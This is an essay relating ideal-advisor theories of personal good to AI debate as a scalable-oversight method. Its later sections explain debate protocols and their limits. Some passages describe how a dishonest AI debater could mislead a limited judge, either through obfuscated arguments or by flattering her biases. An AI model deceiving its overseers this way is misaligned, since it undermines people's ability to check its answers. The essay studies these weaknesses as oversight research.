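# Ideal-advisor theories of value as a target for AI debate on ethics

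## What are ideal-advisor theories, and what is AI debate?

In philosophy, ideal-advisor theories, also known as full-information theories, hold that what is good for a person is whatever a fully informed, error-free version of her would want her actual self to want or pursue. AI debate is a much newer idea from AI safety research, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a human or a weaker AI model judges which has won. Some of the researchers behind debate hoped it would reveal what a person would conclude if she knew everything relevant and could think for as long as she liked. On questions of value, a person in that position would be very nearly an ideal advisor.

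Ideal-advisor theories start from everyday cases in which what people want differs from what would benefit them. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. It also describes someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire for it, but would love it. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016) adds a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries.

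These cases are a problem for the view that a person's good depends on what she wants. The view is plausible because, as Heathwood argues, it is hard to believe that we could benefit someone by giving her things that leave her entirely unimpressed and always will. Philosophers call the principle behind this internalism about personal good, which holds that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. But if a person's good depends on her wants, and the woman wants a marriage that isn't good for her, which wants should count?

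In each case, learning more would change what the person wants. The woman would no longer wish to marry, the pineapple sceptic would acquire a taste for it, and the man would probably push the plate away. So the natural fix is to count informed desires, the ones a person would have if she knew what she was choosing. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, considered a version in which the person has "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting the thing would be like. The forecast has to be emotional because the woman could read an accurate list of her sweetheart's faults and still have no idea how it would feel to live with them for twenty years.

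According to Sobel, informed desires deserve special weight because a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the real option. The woman wants a happy marriage to this man, but that isn't one of her options.

Heathwood doubts that the repair is necessary. He suggests that eating the pie really is good in itself for the man who craves it, but bad for him overall because it frustrates so many of his other desires, such as to avoid feeling sick or to go for a hike. Nobody has to work out what an improved version of him would want. This explains the pie well and might also explain the marriage, which would frustrate years of later desires. The pineapple looks harder to explain because there is no prior desire to satisfy, though a defender could say that the desire arrives with the first bite. So I think the simpler theory is a serious rival, and the idealized person is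 an optional addition.

Those who do add it face a complication: a person who knows everything has different needs from the ones she had before. An essay on the forum LessWrong, co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for her to look up the showing times, but her fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look them up. The philosopher James Griffin similarly noted that he might want caviar if he had an educated palate, but that serving it to him now, without one, would not benefit him.

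The usual answer is to turn the informed self into an advisor, who says what she would want for her actual self rather than for herself in her improved condition. Griffin's informed self can enjoy caviar and still recommend something plainer for Griffin. Norlin (1995), reviewing a critique of these theories by the philosopher Connie Rosati, says each of us would be asking, "What would my fully informed self, my 'Ideal Advisor,' have me pursue?" Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and other defenders of the approach differ over how much the advisor must know and which errors she must be free of.

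### Personal good and moral rightness

A person's good, in this sense, is distinct from the moral rightness of what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the difference with a gift to a development charity. The gift may be morally good and may benefit other people, but whether giving is good for the giver is an open question. Even if it is, that is a different fact from its being morally good. Ideal-advisor theories concern only what is good for the giver. Their defenders therefore have to be selective about which desires count, because a well-informed person may want to sacrifice herself for others, and it would be odd to count the sacrifice as a benefit to her. Sobel notes that it has proved difficult to say exactly which of a person's desires bear on her own well-being.

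Ideal-observer theory has a similar name but concerns morality rather than what is good for a particular person. On this view, which Roderick Firth set out in 1952, an act is right if an informed, impartial and consistent observer would approve of it. Like the ideal advisor, the observer knows a great deal and makes no mistakes, but she is nobody in particular and favours nobody, whereas the advisor is an improved version of one actual person and favours that person. Two sisters might therefore get opposite advice from their advisors about having children, without either advisor being mistaken. An ideal observer judging whether one sister may break a promise to the other has to reach a verdict that holds for both. If a debate is meant to imitate the observer, a judge deciding a moral question should stop favouring herself. If it is meant to imitate the advisor, a judge deciding what would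 be good for her needs to keep her own temperament and attachments, or the answer will be about somebody else.

### How AI debate works

Developers often train AI systems by having people judge the systems' outputs, which works only as long as people can tell good work from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for cases where they no longer can. A person can demonstrate some tasks herself, such as labelling a picture. Others she cannot do but can recognise when done well; few people can do a backflip, but most can see whether a robot has landed one. Some answers, however, have flaws too subtle for her to spot. She could ask another AI system to find the flaw, but the flaw it alleges may not be real, so she needs to hear a reply, and perhaps a reply to that reply. Debate lets this exchange of criticisms and replies continue.

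The difficulty has become more pressing as AI agents work on their own for longer. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), even an expert would find it very difficult to directly evaluate an autonomous agent's full output. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and debate is one of the main approaches to it.

In AI debate, two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making brief statements, up to some limit, and a judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Training rewards each system for winning, and one side's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose flaws in its opponent's case.

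Irving and his co-authors illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bali wins. The judge has changed her mind twice, each time because of a consideration she had overlooked but could assess once somebody raised it. She might have felt sure of her answer at either earlier stage, but stopping then would have been too early, so her confidence does not settle when to stop. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

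Most of what bears on the choice never came up, including the beaches in Bali and the mild Alaskan summer. Irving and colleagues argue that this need not matter if the debaters are strong. A strong debater picks the objection most likely to succeed, so if the passport was Alice's best objection and it failed, the judge has evidence that the others would have failed too. They compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go, who could not have found the moves but can count the score at the end. Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat this claim as something to test in each setting. A mathematical theory also describes how far debate can extend what a limited judge can decide, given ideal play.

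Tests with people give the claim some support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had AI systems debate factual claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. By design, about half the judges started out with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Their accuracy did not improve when a single AI system argued for one answer. Debate helped AI judges less. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop was not statistically significant. The human improvement is real, but 57.6% is still modest accuracy, since guessing between two answers gets half of them right. The questions also had known right answers, without which the judges could not have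 been scored.

### The hope, and Ana's two questions

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) explains why debate might work on questions of value. When someone says what she values, her answer reflects her biases, her ignorance and the limits of her patience. The paper proposes that an AI system should aim at the answer she would give if she had all the knowledge in the world, could think for an arbitrarily long time, and had her biases pointed out in a way that helped her avoid them. It connects this with what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's judgments and principles fit together after full reflection, and presents debate as a way to approximate it.

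Geoffrey Irving described the aim more simply in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019) as doing what humans want "even if we understood all of the consequences". He was happy to include the question "What should we do?" and expected debaters to get into ethics and even metaethics, the study of what moral claims amount to, to answer it. He also described full reflection as a goal that debate would not reach.

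Debate is attractive as a way to approximate the ideal advisor, who has more information than the actual person and makes fewer mistakes. Debaters supply information, and their opponents catch mistakes, including the judge's own. So perhaps a judge who has heard the best case on both sides would reach the same verdict as the idealized person. On an ideal-advisor theory, the idealized verdict constitutes a person's good, meaning that it makes something good for her. A debate would only have to track that verdict, not make anything good itself.

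Suppose a lawyer, Ana, is deciding whether to enter a contemplative religious order, and two AI systems debate the question in front of her. One argues that she should enter, because the week she spends at a monastery every year always leaves her calmer. The other replies that a week's visit reveals little about living there permanently. The first answers that newcomers live in the community for several years before they take final vows, so she could still leave. So far the debate resembles the one about Bali, because Ana remembers her retreats and can look up the order's rules. Then the opponent makes a claim she cannot look up, that those years would change what she wants, so the order would already have shaped her by the time she had to choose.

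Ana also asks, separately, whether she ought to give away most of her income. One system argues that the money would do far more for strangers than it does for her. The other says that she supports her elderly father, and the first replies that she could give away most of her income and still pay for his care. This question is about what Ana morally ought to do, and acting on the answer might leave her worse off. It therefore depends on the approval of the impartial observer, while the question about the religious order depends on the approval of the advisor, who is Ana herself with better information.

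One can doubt that Ana is either of them after the last rebuttal. On the question about the order, she might have to live each life from the inside before she could appreciate it. Norlin, summarising Rosati, contrasts this kind of choice with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, where eating one flavour does not give you a new set of tastes. An advisor who could fully appreciate two very different lives might have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality from which to prefer either. On the question about money, the problem could be Ana's existing moral outlook. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that debate may amplify a weak judge's biases, since a debater can win by telling her what she likes to hear. Irving and colleagues raised this worry in their original proposal, asking whether humans would be "convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments".

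Suppose, though, that the debate works perfectly and Ana learns exactly what her fully informed self would want for her. She can still reasonably ask why she should care. Norlin compares this to the case of a chocolate-hater, who has no reason to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to. Heathwood mentions a worse possibility, that the advisor might find her ignorant original pathetic and wish her ill. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent seems to make the definition circular, because benevolence consists in wanting what is good for the person, which is what we set out to define. A moral verdict may bind Ana whether or not she cares about it, but a verdict about her own good seems to need to matter to her as she is now. If she follows every step of the argument for the religious life and still feels no attraction to it, the ideal-advisor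 theorist has to explain in what sense she would be turning down something good for her.

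## How do the main theories define the idealized person?

Whether Ana would turn down something good by staying out of the religious order depends on who her ideal advisor is, and philosophers have described that person in quite different ways. Most of their descriptions fit one form: X is good for a person, A, if and only if, and because, A's idealized self (usually written A+) would want A to want X.

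"If and only if" means that A+ picks out all of A's goods and nothing else. "Because" means that A+'s wanting explains why those things are good for A. A perfect doctor would also recommend everything that was healthy for A and nothing else, but the recommendation wouldn't make anything healthy. Sobel says that, on these theories, the right sort of desire grounds a person's good and does not merely track it. "Idealized" stands for whatever a particular theory adds to A or takes away. A+ has to begin as A, or the advice would suit somebody else's temperament. "Want A to want" directs the advice at A as she is now, since A+ may have quite different needs.

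### Experience, foresight and plans of life

Sobel traces the approach back to John Stuart Mill, who proposed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, regardless of any feeling that they morally ought to. Philosophers call these people competent judges. They are real people rather than improved versions of anyone, and there are many of them. Sobel's modern restatement concerns a single person. If she is fully acquainted with two options and prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, then that option does more for her well-being.

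Readers disagree about whether the preference of Mill's judges makes a pleasure better or is only good evidence that it is better. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, considers the first reading clearly correct, because Mill introduces the test while asking "what makes one pleasure more valuable than another". The verb "makes" is weak support for that conclusion. Mill also calls the judges a tribunal, but this fits either reading, since some tribunals establish facts and others decide what will be done.

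Henry Sidgwick replaced the panel with the person herself and relied on her foresight instead of experience. His "perfect forecast" covers a single thing that she might get. For her life as a whole, *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) defines her good as what she would now desire and seek if she accurately foresaw the consequences of every course of action open to her and adequately realized them in imagination. Ana would need to foresee her own years in the order and in the law, and let her present desires respond to both. She would not need to find former lawyers who became nuns, whose tastes might differ from hers. But Sidgwick wanted more than this definition provides. He thought that common sense gives the calm desire for one's good on the whole authority over a passing impulse, and a prediction of what someone would desire, however well informed, doesn't supply that authority.

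In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls applied Sidgwick's idea to plans of life. A rational plan must follow certain principles of choice, such as taking the more effective means to an end, or preferring a plan that achieves everything another plan would and more. Among the plans that do, the best for a person is the one she would choose with what Rawls called deliberative rationality. She would reflect carefully, knowing all the relevant facts, on what it would be like to carry out each plan, and pick the one that best realized her more fundamental desires.

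Rawls put no limit on what those desires might be. He imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepted that if this really is the man's nature, counting grass is good for him. Peter Railton, whose definition comes below, accepts the same consequence. He thinks some people might need unappetizing things to flourish, and he would rather call a cruel desire immoral than deny that satisfying it could be good for someone who has it.

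### Desires that survive the facts

Sidgwick and Rawls improve the person's view of her options and let her desires change in response. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tested the desires directly. He called a desire rational if it would survive or arise from "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly calls the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when it could affect the desire. Only the information itself may affect the desire, so Brandt excluded the influence of prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced moods. He required only information available from the science of the day and public evidence, so his idealized person is far from omniscient.

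Suppose Ana dreads convents because one nun was cruel to her at school. Brandt held that common sources of mistaken desires include generalizing from untypical examples, false beliefs, attitudes absorbed from one's culture, and cravings left by early deprivation. If Ana's dread faded as she kept recalling the many nuns she has met on her retreats, then it was irrational and should not bear on what is good for her. If it survived, Brandt would call it rational, because facts and logic had influenced it as much as they could. This is hard to accept, because a phobia can persist through any amount of vivid information, and its persistence seems to show how deep it goes rather than how well it stands up to criticism.

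### What the informed self wants for the actual one

All of these definitions run into trouble if A's good is whatever the improved A would want. The improvement may remove the need that made something good for A, as it did for the film-goer whose informed self had no wish to look up the showing times. Robert Shope named this kind of problem the "conditional fallacy" in 1978 (Egonsson 2006). The fallacy is to explain a fact about A by what would be true if A were different, when that difference would change the fact. *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert 2016) gives clear examples, such as that someone may have reason to seek information or to become more rational, while a fully informed and rational version of her has no reason to do either.

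Egonsson gives the example of a parent buying a record for a daughter who loves hard rock. The parent believes classical music would give her deeper and more intense experiences if she gave it a chance, but knows she will never go through the training this would take. If only informed preferences count, it seems the parent should buy the classical record, which the daughter may never play.

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) changed the question put to the idealized person, A+. A+ is an actual person, A, given unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full knowledge of his physical and psychological constitution, capacities, circumstances and history, including the relevant laws of nature. His reasoning from ends to means is flawless. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, "or, more generally, to seek", if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. According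 to *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Railton framed the question this way to avoid the conditional fallacy. Railton's own explanation is that A+ presumably wants no more information for himself, since there is none left to get, but might still want to want more of it if he were in A's place.

Railton illustrates the procedure with Lonnie, a homesick traveller who feels ill and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and knows that milk would make things worse and that clear fluids would quickly help, even with the homesickness. He also knows that Lonnie would find them distasteful. He takes this into account as a fact about Lonnie, without having to share the distaste, and still wants Lonnie to want the clear fluids.

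Asking what our idealized selves would do can give the opposite answer to asking what they would want us to do. Tubert retells an example that Michael Smith adapted from the philosopher Gary Watson. A woman loses a squash match so humiliatingly that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake the opponent's hand. But if the actual player walked over, she would not be able to stop herself from hitting her opponent. Her fully rational self, knowing this, would want her to leave the court and calm down. Smith (2004), in *Ethics and the A Priori*, calls the idea that we should copy our idealized selves the example model, and the idea that we should do what they would want us to do the advice model. He prefers the advice model because following the example model would lead the squash player to hit her opponent.

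This leaves open how much of A's actual psychology the advisor should treat as fixed. She should allow for the player's temper but not for a thirsty man's desire to drink from a glass that, unknown to him, contains petrol. To solve this, Tubert distinguishes desires that rest on other desires, which reasoning can correct, from desires that don't. The wish to drink from this glass rests on a wish for gin and a mistake about what the glass contains, so the advisor discards it. The wish for gin may rest on nothing further, and the advisor takes it as given. Railton points out another difficulty, which is that A+ may not be psychologically able to set aside his own improved condition when he imagines being A again, so the idealization may change the desires it should reveal. He compares this to how asking people about their preferences can change them, and says that it calls for caution in attributing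 interests to people.

### Wanting and wanting to want

Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, so the verdict is a desire about a desire. David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value*, from a 1989 symposium with Smith and Mark Johnston, also uses a desire about a desire, but for a different reason. For Lewis, values are whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions, and to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict who desires a drug but hates having that desire wants the drug without valuing it. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, meaning that we imagine as vividly as possible what it would be like if it were so.

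Lewis also had to say who "we" are. He thought that someone who calls a thing a value begins by claiming that everyone would be disposed to value it. If that claim fails, the speaker can narrow it to smaller and smaller groups, and finally to herself. His theory concerns value in general, though one can apply it to a single person by taking "we" to mean only her.

Asking what A+ would want A to want, rather than what A+ would want A to have, can give the wrong answer when the wanting itself has effects. Sleep is good for an insomniac, but wanting it badly keeps him awake, so his A+ might prefer that he stop wanting it. Conversely, if a millionaire will pay Ana well to want a saucer of mud, Ana+ might want her to want the mud, although only the money would do her any good. Railton's phrase "or, more generally, to seek" doesn't solve either problem, since trying to fall asleep can be as bad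 as wanting to, and the millionaire could pay Ana to seek the mud. A safer version would have A+ want A to have X for its own sake, rather than for the benefits of wanting it. The common form is best read as shorthand for something like this.

Railton also departs from the form's "because". He says clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts about Lonnie that Lonnie-Plus would reason from, such as his dehydration, his tastes and his ability to acquire new ones. He compares this to radioactive decay. If the laws of physics make the chance of a certain rate of decay one in five, an ideally informed person will judge it to be one in five, but her judgment doesn't make it so. On this account the idealized verdict tracks A's good rather than constituting it. The facts it tracks are still largely about A, though, and Railton insists that this kind of value exists only because humans do.

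An actual person can therefore discover his interests without consulting an idealized advisor. Lonnie might drink the milk, feel worse, and then buy a bottle of 7-Up because the sign looks familiar. He feels better, buys more, and after a few such trips comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, without learning why they help. Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism but doesn't claim that it is reliable. He thinks people often live a normal life without recognizing some of their most fundamental interests.

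Drinks are an easy case because they are only a means to health, which nearly everyone wants. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, tests the account on something good in itself. David, miserable in a foreign city, wants to turn on the radio and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang asks how we could know whether David+, his fully informed self, would want him to go. If David+ alone could tell us, Zhuang argues, the account explains David's good by what David thinks good, which is circular. If we infer the answer from David's present love of music, his good depends on his current state of mind, and the account gives no answer for someone who has never heard any music. If we infer it from what David+ would come to love, it is unclear why an indifferent David should care.

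The charge of circularity looks weakest. David may have an interest that nobody can identify, just as a patient may have an undiagnosed illness. Railton can also accept that David's good depends partly on David's psychology, since he counts a person's constitution among the facts that determine that person's interests. The indifferent David is a harder case, because his indifference conflicts with the idea that made these theories attractive, which is that a person's good has to be something she can care about.

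### Reasons for action

Bernard Williams and Michael Smith were defining what a person has reason to do, which covers more than her own good. Williams, in *Internal and External Reasons* (1981), begins with an agent's "subjective motivational set", which includes her desires, loyalties, emotional reactions, projects and dispositions to judge things good or bad. She has a reason to do something only if she could decide to do it by reasoning from that set along what he later called a "sound deliberative route". A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink the petrol, because his reasoning depends on a false belief.

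For Williams, deliberation is more than matching means to ends. A person can work out how to fit several aims together over time, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to her, or settle what would count as an entertaining evening. Imagination can add new desires and remove old ones, as when someone else helps her imagine an outcome and she loses her desire for it. But she has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her motivational set could lead her to do it. Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family presses him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If such deliberation could not lead him to enlist, he has no reason to, whatever his family says.

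Williams idealizes less than Railton does. He describes a process of deliberation that starts from the actual person and doesn't require her to know everything. He also thinks that a fact she doesn't know gives her a reason only if it is fairly closely relevant to what she is doing. If it isn't, he thinks we should say only that she would have a reason if she knew it. Deliberation might lead Ana from the calm she feels after her retreats to joining the religious order. If no deliberation starting from her motivational set led there, Williams would conclude that she had no reason to join, even if a vastly better informed Ana, changed by what she had learned, would have recommended it.

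Smith keeps the link to the agent's own desires but requires the advisor to be fully rational. On the kind of view he defends, as Baker states it in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, a person has most reason to do something in a situation because her omniscient, perfectly rational counterpart would do it, or advise her to. In Smith's later work the counterpart's desires are also maximally coherent, meaning that they conform to every principle of reason that governs desires. Williams sees no need for different people's idealized desires to agree, but Smith thinks reasons require this agreement, because without it the facts about what we would want would be too arbitrary to justify anything. He accepts that there may be no such agreement, in which case nobody has any reasons of this kind. Even if there is, two people could get different advice if their situations differed, and a difference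 in tastes may count as a difference in situation.

Smith has a good reason for requiring omniscience. Giving the advisor only the relevant facts would be more modest, but the definition would be circular if "relevant" meant "bearing on what she has reason to do". Baker argues that omniscience creates a different problem. Nobody can sensibly deliberate about whether to do something once she is certain, on other grounds, that she will do it. An omniscient person would be certain in this way about all her future actions, so she could never deliberate. Since a perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something, no one could be both omniscient and perfectly rational. Baker leaves open whether the argument also works against theories of personal good such as Railton's. An advisor might escape it, since Ana+ only has to form a wish about Ana's choice, not make the choice herself.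 A more familiar doubt is whether anyone could be fully informed about very different lives.

### An observer with no stake

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it with a certain kind of approval. The observer is not an idealized version of the person asking the question. She knows all the non-ethical facts and perceives them as vividly as if she were experiencing them herself. Firth left out knowledge of ethical facts because including it would make the definition circular. The observer is also disinterested, meaning she has no interest in any particular person, herself included, except as someone of a certain general kind. She is dispassionate, so feelings such as jealousy or love for a particular individual do not affect her. Her reactions to the same act never vary. In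 other respects she is a normal human being.

The table compares the nine definitions.

| Theory | What it adds | What it removes | Whose desires start the process | What the verdict is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Experience of both pleasures | Feelings of moral obligation | The experienced judges' | Which pleasure is more desirable |
| Sidgwick | Accurate foresight, realized in imagination | Mistakes about consequences | The person's own, as they are now | Her good on the whole |
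| Rawls | Relevant facts, careful reflection, principles of rational choice | Plans that violate those principles | The person's own, especially the more fundamental ones | The best plan of life for her |
| Brandt | Available facts, vividly and repeatedly recalled | Desires that the facts extinguish | The person's own | Which desires are rational |
| Railton | Unlimited thought and imagination, full knowledge of herself and her circumstances | Ignorance and faulty means-end reasoning | The person's own | Her non-moral good |
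| Lewis | The fullest possible imaginative acquaintance | Nothing further | Ours, whoever "we" turn out to be | Value in general |
| Williams | True beliefs, imagination, deliberation | Desires that rest on false beliefs | The agent's own, with her loyalties and projects | What she has reason to do |
| Smith | All true beliefs and coherent desires | Incoherence and failures of reason | The agent's own, though everyone's must converge | What she has reason to do |
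| Firth | All non-ethical facts, vividly perceived | Particular interests, passions and inconsistency | Nobody's in particular | Moral rightness |

The theories treat emotion differently. Firth removes love and jealousy towards particular people, whereas Williams counts emotional reactions among the things that give a person reasons, and Sidgwick requires the forecast to be emotional as well as accurate.

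### Ana's two questions

On Railton's definition, whether the religious order would be good for Ana depends on what Ana+, her idealized self, would want for her. Ana+ bases this on knowing how Ana would take to silence and obedience, and how much she would miss practicing law. Ana+ doesn't have to consider whether Ana's clients will find another good lawyer, except as it affects Ana's own peace of mind.

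Suppose we ask Ana+ whether Ana should give away most of her income. She might say no, because security and the freedom to travel matter a great deal to Ana. That wouldn't show that it is morally permissible for Ana to keep the money. Ana+ knows everything about the strangers the money would help, but she cares about them only as much as Ana's own desires, once informed, lead her to. If Ana is rather selfish, learning more may not change that.

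Ana+ might also want Ana to give the money away, but that wouldn't settle the moral question either. Sobel (1998) imagines choosing between preserving 10,000 acres of rain forest and getting an important boost to one's career. A fully informed person could prefer to save the forest, but her preference would not show that saving it does more for her well-being. Ana+'s wish could therefore reflect either what is good for Ana or what Ana cares about at her own expense, and in both cases it is not a judgment about what is right.

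Railton extends his account of personal good to morality. On his account, an act is morally right to the extent that it approximates what would be rational to approve of if everyone's interests counted equally "under circumstances of full and vivid information". With that much information, the interests that count are the ones each person's own A+ would identify. In simplified notation, let v₁(a) measure how well an act a serves the interests of the first person it affects, v₂(a) the second person's, and so on for n people. The right act is the one with the highest total, v₁(a) + v₂(a) + … + vₙ(a).

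The sum makes sense only if we can compare interests across people. Railton assumes that fully informed people would largely agree on whether being one person with one interest satisfied would matter more to them than being another person with a different interest satisfied. He notes that we make a similar but weaker comparison whenever we choose between futures in which we would have different desires. He doesn't assume that these comparisons rest on a single good, such as happiness, so his theory adds up benefits but isn't classical utilitarianism.

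Railton thinks moral facts of this kind can affect events, much as Lonnie's interests affect what he learns to drink. A society that discounts one group's interests creates a potential for discontent, even if everyone believes the society is just. The resulting pressure can push its norms towards including that group. Railton adds that this may not happen. New World plantation slavery, for example, emerged late in history and lasted for hundreds of years.

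Adding other people also weakens the connection with motivation. If Ana learned that her informed self would want her not to want something, she would normally take that as a reason not to pursue it. But she might be unmoved to learn that giving her money away would be best in total. Railton accepts that a perfectly rational person can lack any reason to do what is morally right.

Firth's observer doesn't have to add up anyone's good, so her verdict can differ from Railton's. Suppose Ana pays for her father's care. In Railton's sum, her father's interests count the same as a stranger's, and their relationship matters only through its effects, such as how much he would suffer if she stopped paying. Firth's observer has no special interest in Ana's father, but she might approve of children supporting their elderly parents in general, and so approve of Ana supporting hers even when the same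 money would do more for somebody else. To defend the payments on Railton's standard, a debater would have to show that they do more good than anything else Ana could do with the money, whereas on Firth's he could appeal to the relationship itself.

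## What answer is AI debate meant to reach on a question of value?

Two debaters could argue about Ana's payments to her father at cross purposes, one using Railton's standard and the other Firth's, and the rules of debate don't specify which to use. But the rules do turn the argument into a game, and a game of this kind has a definite result when both sides play as well as possible, just as noughts and crosses ends in a draw. Proponents of debate hope that this result is the right answer. On a question of value, the result depends on the structure of the game and on where the judge's answers come from.

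### One line out of a million

Suppose Alice and Bob debate for six turns, speaking three times each, and the speaker has ten possible statements at every turn. The possible debates form a tree with 10⁶, or a million, complete lines of argument, of which the judge hears one. At two minutes a line, hearing them all would take her about 3.8 years without a break.

To find the result under best play, which game theorists call the value of the game, we work backwards. Give each complete line a score of 1 if the judge would decide for Alice after hearing it, and 0 if she would decide for Bob. Bob speaks last, so he will choose whichever statement leads to the lowest score, and the position he faces is worth that score. On the turn before, Alice will choose the statement that leaves the position worth most to her. Carrying on back to the opening gives a single number:

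V = max(s₁) min(s₂) max(s₃) min(s₄) max(s₅) min(s₆) J(s₁, …, s₆)

Here s₁ to s₆ are the six statements, and J is the judge's score for that sequence. V is 1 if Alice can win whatever Bob says, and 0 if Bob can win whatever Alice says.

Suppose Alice argues that Ana should enter the religious order, and has two possible openings. She could start with how calm Ana feels after her retreats. Bob could then reply that a week shows little about a lifetime, which would convince Ana, or that the retreats are expensive, which wouldn't. He will choose the first reply, so this opening is worth 0, even though Alice would win after the second. Alice could instead start by pointing out that newcomers have years before they take final vows. If Ana would side with Alice after either of Bob's replies to that, the opening is worth 1, and so is the whole game.

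The value of the debate game doesn't depend on who wins most of the lines. An opening that defeats nine replies out of ten still loses if Bob knows the tenth. The value can therefore differ from the verdict of an exhaustive judge, who would weigh all million lines together.

If Bob has ten possible replies on each of his three turns in the six-turn game, Alice needs answers for a thousand possible exchanges to be sure of winning. The judge hears only one of them, which is evidence about the other 999 only if Bob chooses his replies well. Irving and colleagues therefore want the two debaters to be about equally strong. They also treat a change of argument as an admission of defeat. If Alice recommends Alaska, hears Bob's case for Bali and switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. People often change their minds in this way when thinking about their own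 lives, and they are often right to do so.

### What a limited judge can decide

To find out how hard a question such a game could answer, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program limited to polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, the program can decide only fairly easy questions. It can decide harder ones if an AI system gives it an answer along with evidence to check, much as most people can check a finished sudoku faster than they can solve one. Each further turn of debate lets the program decide a harder class of questions. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the program can judge everything in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

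They illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She also has to say how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. Since her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits it in the same way. After about twenty splits, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice had given the right total, Bob would have had no false count to pick.

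Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, and it makes generous assumptions. The judge has little time but never makes a mistake, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. If their computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can exploit the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a different example about primes. Some very large numbers are the product of two primes that nobody can find in practice, although a quick test shows that the numbers are not prime. Alice can claim that such a number is prime, divide the range of possible factors into parts, and assert that no part contains one. Both debaters know she is lying, but neither knows which part contains a factor. Bob has to pick a part to challenge, and he will probably pick wrongly and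 lose.

Bob can end up in the same position with moral arguments. Each step of a long argument may look acceptable even though the conclusion looks plainly wrong. Bob can say there must be a bad step somewhere, but under these rules he loses unless he can find it.

### Human judgment as an oracle

One remedy is to make Alice write out her whole argument in advance, as in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). Bob then points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater never has to do much more work than it took to produce the argument, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

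In this work, the program became a plan in ordinary language, and human judgment became an oracle, a source that answers the program's questions in one step with no account of how it reached the answer. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors imagine a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan says to search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, and analyze the rest. The oracle judges whether a particular study has a clear flaw. People disagree about this, so Alice has to estimate how likely a person is to see the flaw, say three in four. If Bob disputes the estimate, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

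The general claim for debate is that it can verify any solution that "extremely extensive human reflection" could verify. Under suitable assumptions, the amount of human judgment needed does not grow with the length of the argument, but it may still be large. Even if a shift in people's judgments changes the outcome by only the same amount, the published protocol requires millions of samples of human judgment on the one disputed step.

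On this theory, the right answer is whatever the plan would output if somebody carried it out in full and put every question along the way to people as they are. In a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving calls the plan M and the human judge H, so the target is M(H). Nobody could run M in full, and debate is a shortcut to its result.

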